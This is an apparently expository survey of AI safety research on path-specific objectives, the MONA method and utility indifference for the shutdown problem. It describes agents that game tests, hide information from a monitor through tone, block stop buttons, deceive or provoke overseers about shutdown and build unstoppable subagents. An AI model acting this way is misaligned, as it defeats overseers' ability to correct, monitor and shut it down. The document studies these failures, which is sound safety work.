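The longer studies of chatbots have produced conflicting results. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five experiments, one lasting three weeks, with 3,075 participants. Sycophantic chatbots made people feel good in the moment but not more connected to the people in their lives. They also changed how participants approached those relationships, and the paper argues that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge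 each other.

According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues found no significant effect from the kind of chatbot use that the researchers assigned. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

If tastes gradually revert as policy opinions did, the recommender simulation is too pessimistic in one respect, because the drift that remains under a path-specific objective would level off instead of continuing. The net shift in a user's tastes would then depend on how often the service showed her the same thing, and an accurate recommender shows people their favourites very often.

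## Where does the optimization go when the causal model omits a channel?

Proposition 1 rules out an instrumental control incentive on the delicate state only relative to the designers' graph. If that graph omits a real route from the agent's actions to its reward, or wrongly treats that route as approved, the proof is still correct for the graph but gives no guarantee about that route.

Whether the agent exploits such an unmodeled channel depends on how its score is computed. If the designers compute the whole score in a simulator that lacks the channel, the agent gains nothing through it, and any influence it has there is a side effect. *MONA* notes that training in a simulator gives an agent no incentive to use real-world features that the simulator doesn't capture. But designers who want accurate scores will use clicks from real users, or a model learned from those clicks. Those clicks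 include any that the agent gained through the channel, so the score does too.

### Ten units of effort

In an invented example, an agent that runs a news service has ten units of effort. Each unit yields 1 click if spent on better articles, 3 if spent on changing users' preferences, and 2 if spent on forming habits, such as opening the app in every idle moment. The designers class preferences as delicate and don't think about habits.

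| Paths the objective leaves out | Score if all effort goes to quality | To preferences | To habits | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 30 | 20 | Changes preferences |
| Preferences | 10 | 0 | 20 | Forms habits |
| Preferences and habits | 10 | 0 | 0 | Improves quality |

The designers cut the path through preferences, hoping the agent would write better articles, but it puts all ten units into habits and the articles are no better than before. It improves quality only once the designers have cut every path that yields more reward than quality does.

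The agent moves its effort because it maximizes what is left of its score. This happens whenever another path adds more to the score than the effort subtracts. If each unit of effort subtracted 1.5 clicks, building habits would still be worthwhile, but if the designers cut that path too, the agent would do nothing, because quality adds less than 1.5 clicks per unit. The agent may also split its effort. If users had time for only four units' worth of new habits, it would put four units into habits and the other six into quality.

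Whether the effort moves somewhere harmful depends on the case. Suppose an agent puts 10 units of effort into influencing users, and each unit does 2 points of harm if it goes to preferences and 5 if it goes to habits. Cutting the path through preferences then raises the total harm from 20 to 50. If the habit is reading a good newspaper at breakfast, the harm might instead fall from 20 to zero. In the barging example, the agent's effort moved to the long path, as the designers wanted.

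### How a channel escapes the model

The designers may omit a single arrow from the causal model. Farquhar and colleagues note that researchers studying reward tampering often assume that the specification of the reward function can't directly influence the rest of the state. For a recommender, the equivalent assumption would be that a user's tastes don't affect how often she visits.

Suppose this assumption is false in the two-feed example, and a user whose tastes have narrowed visits twice tomorrow instead of once. The designers hold her tastes fixed when they calculate her clicks per visit, but they take the number of visits from real logs. The partisan feed then scores 4 + 5 + 5 = 14, and the mixed feed scores 5 + 5 = 10. The agent shows the partisan feed because it narrows her tastes, even though the designers believe they have removed that incentive. If they had also calculated her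 visits from her default tastes, the partisan feed would have scored 9.

The delicate state can also have a part that nobody observes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the edited graph must then block the paths through this part too, and that designers must know the part's value to compute the score. They also note that psychological states such as beliefs can be hard to observe. If designers measure tastes with a yearly survey and hold the answers fixed, the agent can still get credit for changing tastes that the survey doesn't ask about.

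Sometimes the graph contains the right variable but defines it too coarsely. A shop's chatbot can improve a customer's opinion of a camera by explaining what the camera does or by falsely claiming that it is almost sold out. If the graph has only one variable for her opinion, the designers must approve both methods or neither. To approve only the explanation, they need separate variables for what she has learned and how the chatbot has pressured her, and data that distinguish the two.

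Designers can also mistakenly class a human trait as robust when it needs protection. This could happen with loyalty or trust, since people come to trust advisers who flatter them as well as advisers who are accurate. Classing every human trait as delicate would close these channels, but it would leave a service for people with little to optimize.

The agent can also influence its score through third parties. Suppose the designers hold a user's tastes fixed, but she forwards a post to her brother and his tastes narrow. If his later clicks count at their actual value, the agent has an incentive to choose posts that change the tastes of people's relatives. Writers are another channel. If the agent recommends angry articles, writers will produce more of them, and these may get more clicks from readers whose tastes haven't changed, so holding readers' tastes fixed doesn't close this channel.

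An agent may learn its own model of the world, with variables that don't match the designers'. Holtman describes how to make an agent indifferent to a variable by drawing the model, finding every path to the reward that runs through the variable, and deleting or rerouting the arrows. This requires someone to find the variable, but Holtman observes that a learned model may be almost a black box, in which designers can interpret only the predicted sensor readings. The signal from an input terminal is easy to find because it arrives at a known place in the computer, whereas a user's political beliefs may be spread over thousands of numbers that also encode her age, her mood and the time of day. If the designers override only some of these numbers, the rest can still carry the agent's influence on her beliefs into the score.

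A learned model may also include channels that its designers did not include in their causal diagram. In Holtman's example, an agent's reward is the signal from a sensor that counts paperclips. If the model is accurate enough, it predicts that the agent can raise the signal by making paperclips, tampering with the sensor, or altering the part of its own computer that receives the signal.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

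Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls a similar problem the "nearest unblocked strategy." Arbital's article of that name illustrates it with an AI that maximizes human happiness and responds to each new penalty with the smallest change of plan that avoids it. When the AI plans to give people heroin, its programmers add a penalty of 100 points, and it switches to cocaine. They penalize all the known drugs, and it starts to design a new one. After they penalize every drug that it administers by force, it plans to build a separate machine to administer the drugs, then to pay people to administer them, and then to run an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use.

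The page lists three conditions under which to expect this: the AI is searching for whatever achieves its goal, the range of possible actions is too complicated for people to list every close substitute, and people can't specify exactly what they value. In tic-tac-toe, programmers can forbid the centre square and check that no other square serves the same purpose, but they can't do this for drugs, because the word "poisonous" covers a set of molecules that has no simple chemical description. The boundary between informing someone and manipulating her may be just as hard to write down.

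A path-specific objective handles part of this problem better than a list of penalties. If the designers hold people's preferences at their default values wherever they affect the score, the agent gets no credit for changing them by any method, including methods nobody has thought of. A new drug or style of propaganda doesn't change the score if it works only through preferences. A substitute can raise the score only by working through another variable, as habits did in the effort example.

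Arbital recommends that an AI choose among strategies that people have actively approved, rather than among all conceivable strategies except the forbidden ones. Although a path-specific objective counts only approved paths, the construction behind Proposition 1 is closer to the second approach. The designers remove the arrows into the delicate state and keep all the others, so they approve by default every path they did not think to cut.

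Designers could instead count only a short list of paths, such as the one from an article to the reader's click on it. This would close many unmodeled channels, but the agent would get no credit for anything useful it achieved through other paths.

*Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes the substitute as very similar to the banned strategy and "maybe just as dangerous". An agent that searches for the next-best action won't necessarily find a bad one. The concern is that whatever made the first strategy profitable, such as people's weakness for flattery, often makes similar strategies profitable too. One commenter on Arbital's page accepts the basic argument but doubts that people would build a system that maximizes a goal and excludes bad solutions with improvised penalties, because such a design already looks hopeless for broader reasons.

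### Direct and indirect incentives

Holtman's distinction between direct and indirect incentives covers channels that remain after designers remove the obvious one. The main example is an agent whose emergency stop button works in the real world but does nothing in the agent's planning world, so the agent has no direct incentive to keep people from pressing it.

Suppose the agent is rewarded for making paperclips, and it considers threatening to kill people unless they help. The planning world contains realistic models of people, who are more likely to give in if they can't reach the stop button. The agent may therefore plan to block access to the button first. Its incentive to do so is indirect, because the button matters to the agent only through its effect on how people respond to the threat.

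Holtman says the agent loses this incentive if its model predicts that people will always reach the button in time. If the agent finds a plan with a good chance of success, it may become unsafe. Another safeguard in the design stops the agent when its expected reward exceeds a set limit, but Holtman presents it as a matter of luck whether this plan would exceed that limit. Designers therefore have to find and manage the indirect incentives separately.

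Suppose the designers of a path-specific agent class an overseer's decision to shut it down as delicate, and the overseer also decides how much computing time the agent gets. Flattering her brings more computing time, which helps the agent with its task by an approved path. It may also make her less willing to shut the agent down. The agent gets no credit for that second effect, but it still has a strong reason to flatter her.

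To find such channels, designers have to consider what else the protected variable's neighbours affect. Similarly, the agent in Holtman's example might dismantle the input terminal for scrap metal. Holtman also warns that a learned model's prediction errors may cause a good plan to destroy a safeguard by accident. No known technique provably eliminates this risk, so Holtman recommends several redundant safeguards.

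### Why experiments can't measure the score

Better data can reveal some missing channels. Designers can show different feeds to randomly chosen users and check whether their habits change. If they do, the graph needs an arrow from the feed to habits. But even with a correct graph, experiments can't identify path-specific effects beyond a single step.

The relevant theorem comes from Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. An effect is experimentally identifiable if the results of all possible experiments determine a single value for it. Suppose we want the effect of X on Y along some paths but not others. In models where no hidden factor influences more than one variable, the effect is *not* identifiable if and only if there is a variable W with all of the following:

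- an uncut path from X to W;
- an uncut path from W to Y;
- a cut path from W to Y.

Farquhar and colleagues reverse this criterion when they restate it, writing that the effect is not identifiable if and only if there is *no* such variable. This appears to be a slip, because they immediately name the robust state after one step as an example of such a variable. Their conclusion about effects beyond one step is still correct.

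Avin and colleagues call W a "recanting witness" because it must respond to one value of X along one path and to a different value along the other. In the recommender, loyalty is a recanting witness. The feed affects loyalty, which affects clicks through the number of visits (an approved path) and through the user's tastes (a cut path). To score a new feed, we need the user's visits to reflect the loyalty that feed would produce and the user's tastes to reflect the loyalty the default feed would have produced, but no experiment can give the same user both levels of loyalty at once.

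Their medical example involves AZT, a drug for AIDS patients that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Experiments can't tell us, because pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. We can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches in this model affect survival only through the painkillers.

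A counterexample from their proof shows what information is missing. We can adapt it to a recommender with three equally common user types, where "yes" means a feed would make that type loyal.

| User type | First model: default feed | First model: new feed | Second model: default feed | Second model: new feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

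In both models, the default feed makes two thirds of users loyal and the new feed makes one third loyal. An experiment that randomly assigns feeds can measure these proportions but can't show whether the new feed changes every user's loyalty, as in the first model, or the loyalty of only one type of user, as in the second.

Only loyal users visit tomorrow. Loyalty also narrows their tastes, and in this invented example a visitor clicks 9 times if her tastes have narrowed and 5 times otherwise. Under either model, users in an experiment would average 6 clicks tomorrow with the default feed and 3 with the new one. The path-specific score of the new feed is calculated from the visits of users whom the new feed makes loyal, but with the tastes they would have had under the default feed. In both models, only the first type visits. In the first model, the default feed would have left her tastes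 unchanged, so she clicks 5 times and the average over all users is about 1.67. In the second, it would have narrowed her tastes, so she clicks 9 times and the average is 3.

The difference can change what the agent does. If the new feed also brings 4 more clicks today, it scores 5.67 under the first model and 7 under the second, while the default feed scores 6. The agent therefore keeps the default feed under the first model and switches to the new one under the second, and no experiment can show which choice is optimal for its objective.

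Avin and colleagues note that path-specific effects can be calculated even with a recanting witness if the model is linear, meaning that every effect is proportional to its cause. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) reformulates questions about causal pathways so that future randomized trials could test the answers. It proves that the two approaches remain closely linked unless there is a recanting witness, as there usually is for an agent that plans over several steps.

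A simulator gives an exact score only because its programmers decided how each user would respond to every feed, and experiments on real users can't fully test those assumptions. If the simulator attributes income to an approved variable when it really comes from changed preferences, comparing its predictions with experimental results may not reveal the mistake.

### Cutting the path through every later step

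*MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose first author also led the work on path-specific objectives, describes a method that doesn't require designers to list the delicate variables. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets credit for an action from all the rewards that follow it. MONA gives credit only for the immediate reward $r^I$ and an approval reward $r^A$, which reflects how useful an overseer expects the action to be later. At each step, the agent chooses the action that maximizes

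$$r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t).$$

No reward from a later step enters this sum. If the agent's action changes a person, a sensor or a piece of code in a way that raises later reward, that reward doesn't reinforce the action. This also applies to routes the designers never thought of, so MONA is closer to approving a short list of paths than to forbidding particular ones.

In the paper's test-driven-development experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solves a programming problem in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then writes code that should pass them. The tests earn a reward from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, with a small penalty if there are fewer than ten. The code earns a reward from 0 to 1 for the share of tests it passes, with a small penalty for length. Neither reward depends on whether the tests cover the whole problem.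 David Lindner, one of the researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2025) that this simulates a case where the designers have no ground truth to check the code against.

The agent can cheat by writing correct tests that all have the same output, then writing code that always returns that output. Suppose ten varied tests earn 1 point and honest code passes seven, for a total of 1.7. Ten same-output tests also earn 1 point, but the trivial code passes all ten, for a total of 2. Ordinary training favours the same-output tests because it also rewards them for the extra 0.3 points earned at the next step. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 1 point, so training favours neither.

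The researchers trained the model ten times with each method, using the same rewards. With ordinary training, the model wrote simple tests, and code that scored well on them but badly on separate, high-quality tests. With MONA, it scored lower on the training reward but better on the separate tests. Models trained by either method tried the cheating strategy at some point, but only ordinary training reinforced it.

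In this experiment, cutting the path improved the result the designers cared about. But the tie in the illustration shows that MONA gave the model no reason to write varied tests, so the good outcome presumably depended on what the model already tended to do. The researchers also told the model that it was a "bad programmer" so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected what it explored and learned.

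In a second experiment, optimization appears to get around a restriction. A model summarizes a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the application using only the summary. A monitor penalizes any mention of nationality. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the model's performance.

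The experiment shows that a model can find a channel its monitor misses, but not that the penalty for mentioning nationality caused the model to move the information from words into tone. The researchers once reversed the penalty by accident, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information in its tone. They suggest that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

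MONA doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting a faulty reward within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. MONA also doesn't prevent flattery within a single reply. The paper advises designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately, but this may be difficult with very capable systems, which could do a lot of damage in one step.

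The agent also has an instrumental control incentive on the approval itself, so it may try to make the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. If approval depends on actual outcomes, the path that MONA removed can return. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment with the result obtained when a frozen copy of a model used the summary to make the decision. The agent learned to convey nationality to the frozen model. Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* examines how far outcomes can influence approval before MONA's protection fails.

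Even a well-informed approver can reopen a channel. *MONA* describes an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan decision will turn out. The traders notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer then approves the summary without knowing why it will succeed. In the effort example, suppose clicks from quality arrive at once and clicks from habits arrive in later steps. A MONA agent would put all its effort into quality unless its approver gave credit for the future visits that habits bring. If the approver valued those visits at 2 clicks per unit of effort, the agent would put all ten units into habits.

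## How does utility indifference work, and where does it fail?

Utility indifference adds a reward to compensate for the effects that run through an event, such as the agent's shutdown, rather than leaving those effects out. The agent then expects the same utility whether or not the event happens.

### The AI and the detonator

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes an imagined AI whose motivations nobody fully understands. A person holds a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first sign that it is turning against people. This isn't much protection, because the AI can first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong argues that if the AI valued being blown up exactly as much as successfully turning against people, it would leave the detonator alone, because a plan without that extra step is simpler and less likely to fail.

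The designers could try to set these two values equal by hand, but they would have to know how much the AI values turning against people, and if they knew that, they would simply remove the motive. Armstrong's method avoids the problem. Let X be a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, and suppose the explosives almost certainly go off if X = 1 but not if X = 0. Take all the possible worlds that share the same history up to X, and call them $E_1$ if X = 1 and $E_0$ if X = 0. If $u$ is the AI's utility and $U(E)$ its average over a set of worlds, the new utility is

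$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0) \;\text{ in } E_1, \qquad v = u \;\text{ everywhere else.}$$

If the AI expects 80 when X = 0 and 5 when X = 1, the correction adds 75 in the second case, so it expects 80 either way. Armstrong proves that the probability of X = 1 then has no effect on the AI's decisions before X.

He recommends a quantum measurement because its probability stays constant and the AI can't predict the result. If the AI learned that X = 0 was impossible, computing $U(E_0)$ would mean dividing zero by zero. He also warns that an AI that rewrites itself might stay indifferent to X but defeat the purpose, for instance by placing more value on turning against people in worlds where X never happens.

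### The compensated utility

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) apply the idea to a shutdown button. They call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. In their model, the agent acts once, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. The programmers have a normal utility function $U_N$, which may contain mistakes, and a function $U_S$ that rewards shutting down. They want to combine the two so that the agent shuts down after a press, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and builds other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise it should maximize $U_N$.

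The obvious combination, which uses $U_N$ if nobody presses the button and $U_S$ if someone does, can give the agent a reason to manipulate the programmers. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutting down is worth S, and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By giving up 1 point of normal utility, the agent can deceive them and lower this probability to 0.1, or provoke them and raise it to 0.9. Leaving them alone has an expected utility of 5 + 0.5S. Deceiving them has an expected utility of 8.1 + 0.1S, which is better if S is below 7.75. Provoking them has an expected utility of 0.9 + 0.9S, which is better if S is above 10.25. If manipulation didn't reduce normal utility, the agent would leave them alone only if S were exactly 10.

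No fixed number stays right for long. As Soares and colleagues point out, an agent that starts out indifferent may win a lottery, expect more from normal operation, and so gain a reason to prevent its shutdown. They therefore let the correction depend on the agent's first action $a_1$:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button,}\\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if someone presses it,}\end{cases}$$

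$$f(a_1) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

Let $q$ be the probability of a press after action $a_1$. The agent's expected utility is

$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] + q\left(\mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1] + f(a_1)\right).$$

Inserting the definition of $f$ cancels the shutdown utility and leaves $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ in the second bracket as well. The weights $1-q$ and $q$ add up to 1, so

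$$\mathbb{E}[U;\, a_1] = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1].$$

Until the agent learns whether anyone has pressed the button, it therefore maximizes its normal utility given that nobody does. In the example above, leaving the programmers alone scores 10 and deceiving or provoking them scores 9, whatever S is. After a press, the agent's second action can't change $f$, so it maximizes $U_S$ and shuts down.

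Soares and colleagues say the agent makes its first choice as a normal agent would if it believed nobody would press the button. The faults below follow from this.

### The agent doesn't protect its shutdown mechanism

Suppose the agent is starting a construction project and has to write software for the heavy machinery. It can make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes a little extra work. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any normal utility, however little, to do this.

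| | Machinery obeys the button | Machinery ignores the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction after a press | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total after a press | 99 | 100 |

Machinery that ignores the button does great damage after a press, which lowers the agent's shutdown utility. The correction rises by the same amount, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore builds machinery that nobody can stop, because doing so saves it 1 point of work.

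The same goes for other software agents it creates. If someone presses the button, the original agent shuts down, but its subagents may keep running. The original agent also has no reason to repair a broken button, and it will delete its own shutdown code if this makes the rest of the program slightly faster.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* traces this fault to the minus sign in front of the shutdown utility and advises designers to "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function." It adds that an agent has a different problem if it judges the future by today's correction. The agent then disapproves of later versions of itself that will use a new correction, so its plans are inconsistent over time.

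The programmers could try to put a penalty for unstoppable machinery into $U_N$, and the correction wouldn't cancel that penalty. Soares and colleagues reject such penalties as a general solution because the agent would look for the nearest unblocked strategy.

They consider this fault harder to fix than the others because it comes from the compensation itself. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal maximizer before the shutdown button is pressed can't also make sacrifices for what happens afterward. It is also unclear how much the agent should sacrifice. If it put preserving its shutdown mechanism above everything else, it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

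### It accepts bad bets against being shut down

A 2023 post by Audere, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, gives an example of a bad bet. An agent that wants paperclips can place a bet in a sealed container, which people will open long after they have decided whether to press the button, so the bet has no effect on their decision. The agent gains one paperclip if nobody presses the button, but people destroy a million paperclips if someone does.

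If the probability of a press is 99%, the bet loses about 990,000 paperclips on average. The agent still accepts it, because it considers only the case where nobody presses the button, and in that case it gains one paperclip. Raising the probability or the stake doesn't change its choice.

Any plan that works only if the agent keeps running is a bet of this kind. For example, the agent may dig up a road today for month-long repairs even if the programmers have scheduled a shutdown for tomorrow. Its predictions include the shutdown, but its score gives no weight to the case in which the shutdown leaves a hole in the road.

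### It tries to make "no press" good news

In the two faults above, the agent ignores what happens after a press. It can also use a press to exclude bad outcomes from its score. In an example from Soares and colleagues, someone tosses a coin, and the agent gets 10 points for heads and none for tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. But it can build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button after tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

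An invented example shows how much the agent may give up for this. The agent can choose a safe project worth 50 points, with a 10% chance that the button is pressed, independent of the project's outcome. Or it can buy a lottery ticket that has a 1% chance of winning 100 points and is otherwise worthless, and build a device that presses the button whenever the ticket loses.

| Option | Chance of a press | Average normal utility, counting 0 after a press | Agent's score |
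|---|---|---|---|
| Safe project | 10% | 45 | 50 |
| Ticket with the device | 99% | 1 | 100 |

With the device, "no press" means that the ticket has won, so the agent scores this option at 100 and takes it. The ticket will almost certainly lose, and the agent will be shut down. Without the device, a ticket would score only 1, because "no press" would be unrelated to the draw.

The device has to be very reliable. If it presses the button after a fraction $r$ of losses and never after a win, the ticket scores $1/(1-0.99r)$. This is about 17 when $r$ is 95%, and it exceeds 50 only when $r$ is at least about 99%. A less extreme gamble would not need such a reliable device.

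An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button may commit itself to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button. Soares and colleagues also describe the reverse case, where the agent has an incentive to change the programmers if they tend to shut it down when it receives what it considers very good news.

An agent can also have this fault without compensation. Arbital describes an agent that gives a fixed weight of 75% to its normal utility if nobody presses the button and 25% to its shutdown utility if someone does. When an asteroid is almost certain to hit the Earth, this agent arranges for the button to be pressed if and only if the asteroid hits. It then calculates as if the probability of an impact were only 25%. Both agents calculate the value of "no press" using only the cases in which nobody presses, and both can influence which cases those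 are.

Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. The agent would predict what would happen if something kept the button from being pressed, without treating this as evidence about anything else. A losing ticket would still lose, so the ticket would score 1 and the agent would choose the safe project. Causal indifference uses interventions in this way, and the next section compares it with path-specific objectives.

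### Armstrong's chance event

The lottery device doesn't work on Armstrong's original version, because that version's correction uses a chance event that the agent can't influence. For example, the signal from the shutdown button might travel through a wire that fails by pure chance one time in a million. The correction compares worlds where the signal arrives with worlds that have the same history but where the wire fails.

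That history includes the lottery draw. If the ticket loses and the device presses the button, the agent is compensated with what it would have had if the signal had failed, which is a losing ticket worth nothing. The ticket with the device therefore scores 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0 = 1, so the agent chooses the safe project, which scores 50. This depends on the agent leaving it to chance whether the signal fails. If the agent could make the signal fail only after a win, there would be no worlds in which the ticket loses and the signal fails, so the correction after a loss would be undefined.

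However, the agent now acts as though the signal always fails, even though it fails only once in a million times. It will therefore bet at any odds that it won't be shut down. Soares and colleagues object that Armstrong's version still leads agents to take bad gambles like this.

The agent may even want someone to press the button. Suppose a stranger offers it a bet in which it wins 10 points if the wire is faulty and loses 1 point otherwise. If nobody presses the button, the agent uses the true odds and expects to lose about 1 point. If someone does, it plans as though the wire is faulty and expects to win 10. So once it has accepted the bet, it has a reason to get its button pressed. This is consistent with Armstrong's proof, which shows that the AI is indifferent to the result of the chance event, not to whether the event takes place.

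The sources disagree about whether Armstrong's version preserves the shutdown mechanism. Soares and colleagues say that the version in a later paper of his does, while Arbital says that the version in the 2010 report does not. The 2010 formula supports Arbital's claim. In the machinery example, the worlds in which the signal fails have utility 99 if the machinery responds to the button and 100 if it doesn't. The correction gives the worlds in which the signal arrives the same two utilities, so the agent still builds the machinery that doesn't respond to the button.

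### Audere's impossibility proof

Audere shows that no general method can avoid all such trouble, because two conditions that designers would probably want are incompatible. Both concern an event to which the agent should be indifferent:

- **Sane pure bets:** if two actions make the event equally likely, the agent prefers the one with the higher expected utility.
- **Weak indifference:** if one action has higher expected utility than another both when the event happens and when it doesn't, the agent prefers it, even if the two actions make the event more or less likely.

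An agent that breaks the second condition is in effect willing to pay to change the probability of the event.

In Audere's example, Northland and Southland are at war. An agent that should be indifferent to the result can send a courier to either country with a bet on either side. The courier is a pacifist, and he is so persuasive that the country he visits will probably surrender. He also charges a small fee for carrying a bet against the country he is visiting.

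| Courier goes to | Bet on | Payoff if Northland wins | Payoff if Southland wins | Chance that Northland wins | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northland | Northland | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Northland | Southland | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Southland | Southland | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Southland | Northland | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

If the courier goes to Northland, sane pure bets requires the agent to bet on Southland, because this has the higher expected payoff and doesn't affect the war. But sending him to Southland with the same bet pays 0.1 more whoever wins, because it avoids the fee, so weak indifference requires the agent to prefer that. With the courier in Southland, sane pure bets favours betting on Northland. Weak indifference then favours sending him to Northland with that bet, which is where the agent started, so its preferences are circular.

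Utility indifference gives up sane betting. If a Northland victory stands for "no press", the compensated agent considers only the payoffs when Northland wins, so it sends the courier to Northland with a bet on Northland. This option scores 1.0 by that measure, but its expected payoff is only 0.1. With a different bet, the agent could have expected 0.8 with the same chance of a press. An agent that maximizes expected payoff makes sane bets, but it chooses an option worth 0.8 partly because the courier changes who is likely to win.

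The proof applies to every utility function that distinguishes between at least two outcomes. Audere concludes that a solution to the shutdown problem has to break at least one of the conditions, ideally in limited ways that aren't dangerous, but doesn't conclude that the problem is unsolvable.

In the comments, one reader argues that sane pure bets is a bad requirement. Suppose an AI tasked with raising human intelligence can either run careful studies or release a virus that raises intelligence sooner and makes people love the AI. In both cases there is almost no chance that anyone will press the button, so the condition requires the AI to choose the virus. But after the virus, people refrain from pressing it only because the AI has changed their minds, so equal probabilities of a press don't show that the AI has left people's judgment alone.

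Another reader thinks the agent should care only about cases in which its shutdown button isn't pressed, since it shouldn't be planning for good outcomes for itself after a press. Audere replies that this agent would risk a million dollars to win one cent on a bet that nobody will press the button. A third reader rejects indifference as a goal and thinks agents should want to shut down when their users want them to. Someone answers that such an agent would also have a reason to influence what its users want.

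### Thornley's assessment

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley reaches a similar conclusion about preferences in general, proving that agents with certain ordinary-looking preferences will often try to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button. One theorem shows why indifference is hard to maintain. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 4, it must prefer a long run with 5 to that short run. It can therefore lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. In the other 30, it has a reason to influence the button.

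This result assumes that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, which Thornley calls Option Set Independence. Utility indifference violates this assumption because its correction makes the value of being shut down depend on what the agent could have achieved by continuing. The agent values a shutdown after 3 facts as much as 5 facts if continuing would have brought 5, but only as much as 4 if continuing would have brought 4. Thornley finds the approach somewhat promising, but notes that the agents still fail to be shutdownable in the ways Soares and colleagues describe.

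Thornley instead proposes dropping the assumption that the agent always prefers one of two options or is indifferent between them. In a second paper with the same main title, *The Shutdown Problem*, he suggests training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, by giving them less reward if they keep choosing runs of the same length. Lacking a preference differs from indifference because an indifferent agent will prefer whichever option becomes slightly better, while an agent without a preference may still have none after a small improvement.

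*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a 2020 proposal by Holtman that keeps the idea of a correction, adding a term to cancel the expected effect of changing an agent's goal.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) questions whether the problem justifies such methods. He argues that existing arguments and theorems need substantial further assumptions to show that people would struggle to shut down an AI that was about to cause a catastrophe, and that the proposed technical solutions make AI systems perform much worse. His version of the problem drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, because he sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Under this version, the arm that presses the button after tails would be acceptable, but an agent that does something destructive to provoke a press would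 not.

Thorstad also distinguishes between conditional and unconditional preferences. His dog picks up something disgusting and would prefer to eat it, but drops it when asked. The dog doesn't need to be indifferent to the request to obey it. Soares and colleagues give their agent the same kind of conditional preference, so it wants to shut down once someone has pressed the button. The hard part is how it behaves before then, when it can still affect whether anyone presses the button and what happens if they do.

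## Which failures of utility indifference does a path-specific agent share?

Most of the faults of utility indifference arise because the agent plans only for the case where nobody presses the shutdown button. Causal indifference, a path-specific objective for the same problem, makes the agent plan for both cases, so it has no reason to arrange for an unpressed button to be a sign of good outcomes or to build machinery that nobody can stop. It still accepts some bad bets, ignores signs that people are about to shut it down, and may manipulate its overseer as a side effect.

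### The instruction as a delicate state

Carey and Everitt compare the two methods in one model, the shutdown problem. The agent makes a first decision $D_1$. A human then gives an instruction $H$, which either asks the agent to shut down ($H=0$) or lets it continue ($H=1$). The agent then makes a second decision $D_2$, which affects whether it shuts down. $S=0$ means the agent and all its subagents have stopped. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can shape the conversation so that the user doesn't want to leave, and if she leaves anyway, it can open a new chat window.

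At its first decision, a utility-indifferent agent maximizes $\mathbb{E}[U_N \mid H=1]$, its normal utility in the cases where the human lets it continue. A causally indifferent agent chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,U_N \mid do(H=1)\,\right] + \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\,U_S \mid do(H=0)\,\right].$$

The agent adds the normal utility it would get if an intervention set the instruction to "continue" and the shutdown utility it would get if an intervention set it to "shut down". Both terms count equally, however likely a shutdown request is. Designers could choose other weights, but the agent can't change them.

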